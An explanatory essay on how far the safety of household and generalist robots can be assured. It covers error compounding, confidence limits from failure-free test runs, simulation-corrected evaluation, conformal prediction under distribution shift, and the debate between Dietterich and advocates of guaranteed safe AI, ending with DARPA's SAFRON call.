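A robot that works out its own rules first has to choose the right rule and then ground it in the right objects. Suppose it chooses correctly in 95% of the situations where a rule matters, and grounds the rule correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both steps right in

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

or about 90% of situations. Perfect enforcement can't raise this figure.

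Independence matters much less here than it does for two safeguards that back each other up. The figure ranges from 90%, if the two errors never occur in the same situation, to 95%, if they always occur together.

A longer chain of steps is more likely to contain an error. A robot that also has to estimate its own position, predict people's movements and model its brakes has five steps to get right. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the robot gets all five right only 77% of the time. Keeping the total error rate below 1 in 10,000 would require an average error rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step.

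Most errors do no harm, since a robot that misplaces a boundary may never go near it. But if a robot with the two 95% steps meets 20 such situations a day, it makes about two errors a day. If one error in 100 hurts someone or breaks something, the robot does harm about once every seven weeks.

### What thirty clean runs show

If a robot fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 30 runs,

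(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A robot that fails almost one time in ten would still complete 30 test runs without a failure about one time in 20. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, which gives 10% for 30 runs.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies report success rates from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40. If no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 14% after 20 trials and 7% after 40.

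To support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At two minutes per run, that takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, not counting the time to refill the cups. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. If the team changes the robot to fix the fault, strictly speaking it has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different robot. Even with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each did 20 tasks a day would fail 20 times a day.

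*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with cars. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, the paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the formula above, the test supports this conclusion with only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take about three million miles without an intervention.

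They also point out that the result could stop being true. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The same could happen in a hospital if staff learned that the robot always gives way and began to step in front of it.

### Borrowing from simulation

Simulated runs are cheap, but their results can differ from those of a real robot. Badithela and colleagues use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, calculates

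estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

SureSim estimates a policy's average real-world score by taking its average score in simulation and adjusting it by the average difference between real and simulated scores on objects the robot has handled in both settings. Suppose a policy averages 0.80 over 760 simulated objects, and on the 60 of them also tested in reality, its real scores average 0.10 lower than its simulated ones. The estimate is then 0.70. SureSim also gives a confidence interval, which is valid for any number of trials as long as the scores have known limits.

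Badithela and colleagues tested how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate would handle other objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. Each attempt scored between 0 for no grasp and 1 for a complete success. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Adding the simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than a quarter.

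The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which objects the robot will have difficulty with. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. The correlation was 0.72 in the tomato test. For π0, a general-purpose robot model, it was 0.59 with one set of starting positions, and the saving was just over 20%. With an easier set of positions, the correlation was −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

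Adding simulations can narrow the interval only so far, because the 60 paired objects limit how precisely the method can estimate the simulator's error. Badithela and colleagues consider this limit an advantage because it prevents overconfidence. They compared SureSim with control variates, an earlier method that lacks a guarantee for small samples. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the earlier method's intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulations.

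SureSim's guarantee assumes that all the objects are random draws from the range of objects the robot will meet. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The team removed simulated objects unlike the real ones, but the assumption still holds only approximately.

Cutting the number of trials by a quarter also does little to help measure rare failures. It would still leave 22,500 of 30,000 trials to run, and even that reduction would require a simulator that predicts the rare failures. The score covered only grasping and placing, so a robot that crushed a bag of crisps on its way to the box could still have scored 1.

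Sinha and colleagues think safety cases for generalist robots will have to rely on such combinations because testing dangerous behaviour in the real world is dangerous. They want evaluation to continue after deployment and to score failures by severity, so that a scald counts for more than a crushed bag.

### When the next case differs from the last

A coverage probability applies to the next case only if that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. A new home can violate this condition even if everything in it appeared in the calibration cases.

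Suppose a robot's corrected distance estimates are too large for 10% of calibration images. The error rate is 6% for images without a child and 46% for images with one, but only a tenth of the images include a child. In a home where half the images include a child, the overall error rate rises to 26%, even though the rate for each kind of image stays the same.

A stronger guarantee for a new home requires data from more homes, not just more images from the same ones. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 images from ten homes and wants a threshold for the eleventh. The homes must be exchangeable, so each gets a single score, such as the 95th percentile of overstatement across its images. Using the largest of the ten scores as the threshold covers the next home with probability 10/11, or 91%. A claim of 99% would require 99 homes chosen in the same way as future customers' homes, and the homes of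 volunteers who live near a robotics laboratory may not meet that condition.

The robot's own choices can also break exchangeability. Suppose it compares ten routes past a patient that all have the same true clearance. Each corrected estimate has a 10% chance of being too generous, and the errors are independent. If the robot takes the route with the highest estimate, it picks an overestimate whenever there is one among the ten, which happens

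1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

of the time. The guarantee was correct for a route picked at random, but the robot picked the one that looked best. An engineer can repair this particular case by calibrating on the largest overstatement among all ten routes in each scene, at the price of a wider margin.

In a related problem, which statisticians call feedback covariate shift, a system's decisions change the data it receives next. For example, a filter that keeps a robot away from people will change how people move around it. At a 2025 RSS workshop on uncertainty in robotics, Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins University presented work that uses conformal prediction under this kind of shift for systems that learn while obeying constraints.

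Several extensions of conformal prediction recover part of the guarantee:

- Weighted methods count some calibration examples more than others. In the example with children, each image with a child would count five times as much, because such images are five times as common in the new home. The engineer has to know that ratio, and no weight can make up for a hazard that never appears in the calibration data.
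- Robust methods assume a limit on the change. If the probability of any event differs by at most five percentage points between the old and new homes, calibrating for 95% coverage leaves at least 90%. The old data can't show whether five points is enough.
- Adaptive methods, such as the one Cao and Bansal used, control the long-run share of misses even if conditions change. A 10% share still allows 100 misses in 1,000 steps, and many of them could occur when a child is near.

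Adaptive methods also need the correct answer after each decision. The next camera image shows how far off a prediction was, but it doesn't show that the robot chose the wrong rule. If nobody complains when a robot enters a private room, the robot may record the entry as a success.

Researchers haven't settled how useful such guarantees are in practice. The organisers of the RSS workshop listed as open questions how these methods can deal with changing conditions and whether their formal assurances matter to industry. They also asked whether the methods' value comes from the theory or from the rough measure of uncertainty beneath it, which someone still has to get right.

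### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

A robot could try to avoid the problem by detecting when its situation is unlike its training data, or "out of distribution." The term had a fairly clear meaning for the Jenga-pulling robot, because its world model learned from a known set of recordings. But many newer robots use a language or vision model trained on much of the internet, and Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for anything to be out of distribution for the internet.

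Part of the difficulty is practical. Developers rarely publish the training data, so an engineer can't check whether it included a wet-floor sign. Training several copies of a model and measuring their disagreement, as UNISafe does, costs too much for models of this size.

The idea of familiarity also becomes less useful. The internet contains many pictures of lamps, cords and glass pitchers, so a lamp with its cord round a pitcher's handle might look familiar to the model. That doesn't show that the model can predict what happens when a robot pulls the lamp. And a room with bizarre wallpaper might be unlike any picture online without being dangerous.

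Different parts of a robot can also be trained on different data. The part that names objects may have been trained on millions of images of kitchens, and the part that controls the arm on only a few hundred demonstrations in one laboratory. A kitchen can then resemble the first part's training data but not the second's.

Sinha and colleagues suggest concentrating on uncertainty that matters for the task and can help the robot choose an action, such as asking, exploring or withdrawing. They also want the stated uncertainty to match measured error rates. This seems more useful than a general novelty test, but someone still has to measure those error rates in conditions like the ones the robot will face, and rates measured in ten homes may not hold in an eleventh.

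### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, thinks these difficulties rule out a proof. He made the argument in a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong.

Dietterich's argument starts from standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards and uses the failure rates of parts such as brakes. A machine that relies on perception also has to estimate how uncertain its perception is. Dietterich considers this a solved problem for ordinary randomness in familiar conditions. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which he calls epistemic, is much harder. To detect a new kind of object, the system needs an internal representation in which new things look different from known ones. He believes nobody can guarantee this for things nobody has seen. Prediction has the same problem, because the machine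 also has to anticipate toddlers, kangaroos and people on vehicles that don't exist yet.

He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need perfect knowledge of what the system doesn't know.

In the two-coordinate example from Mootz and colleagues, no monitor of the latent state could distinguish a safe run from a dangerous one, which supports a central step of this argument. But the conclusion seems too broad. The robot in the unmapped, static building has a safety proof that doesn't depend on recognising new objects, because the robot treats every spot as forbidden until its sensors show that the spot is free.

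That strategy works because free space is easy to recognise and usually plentiful. A household robot that applied the same strategy to the meaning of objects would have to treat every object as fragile, hot, private and tied to something else until it had evidence otherwise. It would be safe, but it could do almost nothing. Dietterich's objection is therefore strongest for intangible requirements, because it is hard to detect either the danger or its absence.

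The post's author agreed with Dietterich's general claim but denied that it affected his own narrower claim about designing cars that don't cause accidents. He relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. Near a pedestrian, for example, a car must always be able to brake in time to stay at least 50 centimetres away, even if it accelerates during its reaction time.

The post originally claimed that cars following these rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong or others broke the rules. Another commenter objected that a car could also misjudge a slippery road or the layout of a junction. The author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for lightning strikes. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it covers only accidents the cars cause. A home robot that pulled down the pitcher might not be to blame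 if the owner had left the cord round the handle, but the pitcher would still be broken.

Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers could then measure progress by how much they had reduced the assumptions. The author liked the idea and renamed the post.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues defend a more ambitious programme, which they call guaranteed safe AI. In it, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These three parts correspond closely to the dynamics, the failure set and the safety proof in control theory.

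The verifier can give an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computation, rather than prove that failure is impossible. Agustín Martínez Suñé makes this point in reply to a critic who thought that advocates were promising failure rates of zero. He adds that the specification can refer to probabilities of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part. Specifications range from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. A rule in ordinary language interpreted by a black-box model is only level 2, and CORE belongs roughly there. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10. Informal testing is level 1, a standard set of tests is level 2, and the strong guarantees the programme aims for begin at level 8.

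Dalrymple and colleagues give a household robot as one example. Its specification includes cleaning, fetching things and "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and its world model has to cover varied homes and the robot's own limits. The example shows what their programme would have to deliver, but it states the intangible requirement, avoiding harm, only in ordinary words. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute can fail once a system starts to optimise for it.

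One way to make specification easier is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. For example, an engineer can define a collision with a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly which images show one. This approach helps when a robot must keep a pitcher from falling, because a fall is a physical event, but it helps much less when the robot must avoid upsetting a nervous patient.

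Critics also object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that the verifier has approved for n steps should remain safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, that is 99%. But to justify that ε by the rule for clean runs, a team would need about 300,000 independent steps without a modelling error, taken from the places where the robot will work.

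Their second answer is that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This may apply to the very powerful systems that mainly concern them, but it doesn't apply to a household robot that can break a pitcher because it predicts badly.

Their third answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and a good reason to prefer such a model. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, though they aren't more likely to be correct.

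### People in the model

People are probably the hardest thing to model in a home. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them, without trying to predict which one will happen. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats disturbances the same way.

One of the paper's authors later defended the programme in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on that piece asked how anyone could produce such a set for human psychology and be certain that it includes everything a person might do. The set could include every physically possible movement, but the guarantee may then become impossible to satisfy, as it did for the robot that had to stay 1.2 metres from someone who might walk anywhere. A smaller set lets the robot work, but a real person might do something outside it.

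The critic quoted in *In Response to Critiques* therefore doubts that useful sets of this kind are feasible. The critic supports monitoring systems while they run, but thinks monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee.

That criticism applies only to unconditional guarantees. A proof that a vehicle will stop if its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s² is conditional, and it gives the engineer a good reason to monitor the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors to check for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. They also advise developers to assume that conditions will change after deployment.

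But a monitor can respond only to signs it detects. It can detect weak brakes as soon as the vehicle slows less than expected. But if the model leaves out the lamp's cord, all its predictions may be accurate until the cord pulls tight. For hazards like this, monitoring faces Dietterich's original problem.

Dietterich also wants monitoring, though he doesn't present it as part of a proof. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025), a talk outline, treats safety as a control problem. Operators look for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions the system was designed for, and engineers keep changing the design. In his LessWrong comment, he warns that the biggest threat to this work is often budget cuts and staff turnover, which no barrier function covers.

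### What DARPA asked for

DARPA, a US defence research agency, has funded work on the same question. Its call for proposals, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, is about how, and to what extent, anyone can assure that robots using foundation models will behave "only as directed and intended". Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

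The behavior a person directs can differ from the behavior they intend. Someone who tells a robot to move a lamp also intends it not to break a nearby pitcher, but a proof that the robot follows instructions would cover only moving the lamp.

DARPA accepts probabilistic assurances instead of absolute proof, as long as their assumptions are clear. It prefers methods that extend as far as possible to complex instructions in open environments. It also accepts negative results, such as a proof that every robot of a certain type will misbehave in response to some short instruction, but these must apply to robots with state-of-the-art abilities.

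Applications closed on 13 January 2025, and DARPA lists the topic as still active. Each award pays only $100,000 to $300,000 for up to 12 months, roughly one person's work for a year. The call therefore shows what the agency considers worth exploring, and it allows for a negative answer.

### Do the two sides mean the same thing by a guarantee?

Much of the dispute disappears once the claims are written out. For any robot and any harm,

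chance of harm ≤ chance of harm while the assumptions hold + chance that the assumptions fail

A verifier bounds only the first term. If it proves a bound of one in a million, but the world model has a 2% chance of leaving out something important, the total is still about 2%. Dietterich objects that nobody can bound the second term in an open world. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their guarantees as relative to a world model, so the two positions are compatible on this point. A probabilistic specification doesn't remove this dependence, because the verifier calculates its probabilities from the same model.

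The definition of guaranteed safe AI still conflicts with Dietterich's position, because it also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, if necessary by assuming the worst. Engineers may be able to come close to this for an aircraft controller or a lock on a DNA synthesiser, because they can restrict what the system does and what reaches it. In an ordinary home, the requirement amounts to complete knowledge, which Dietterich considers impossible. A proof about the lamp could cover every position of the cord, but only if a person or a model had first included the cord.
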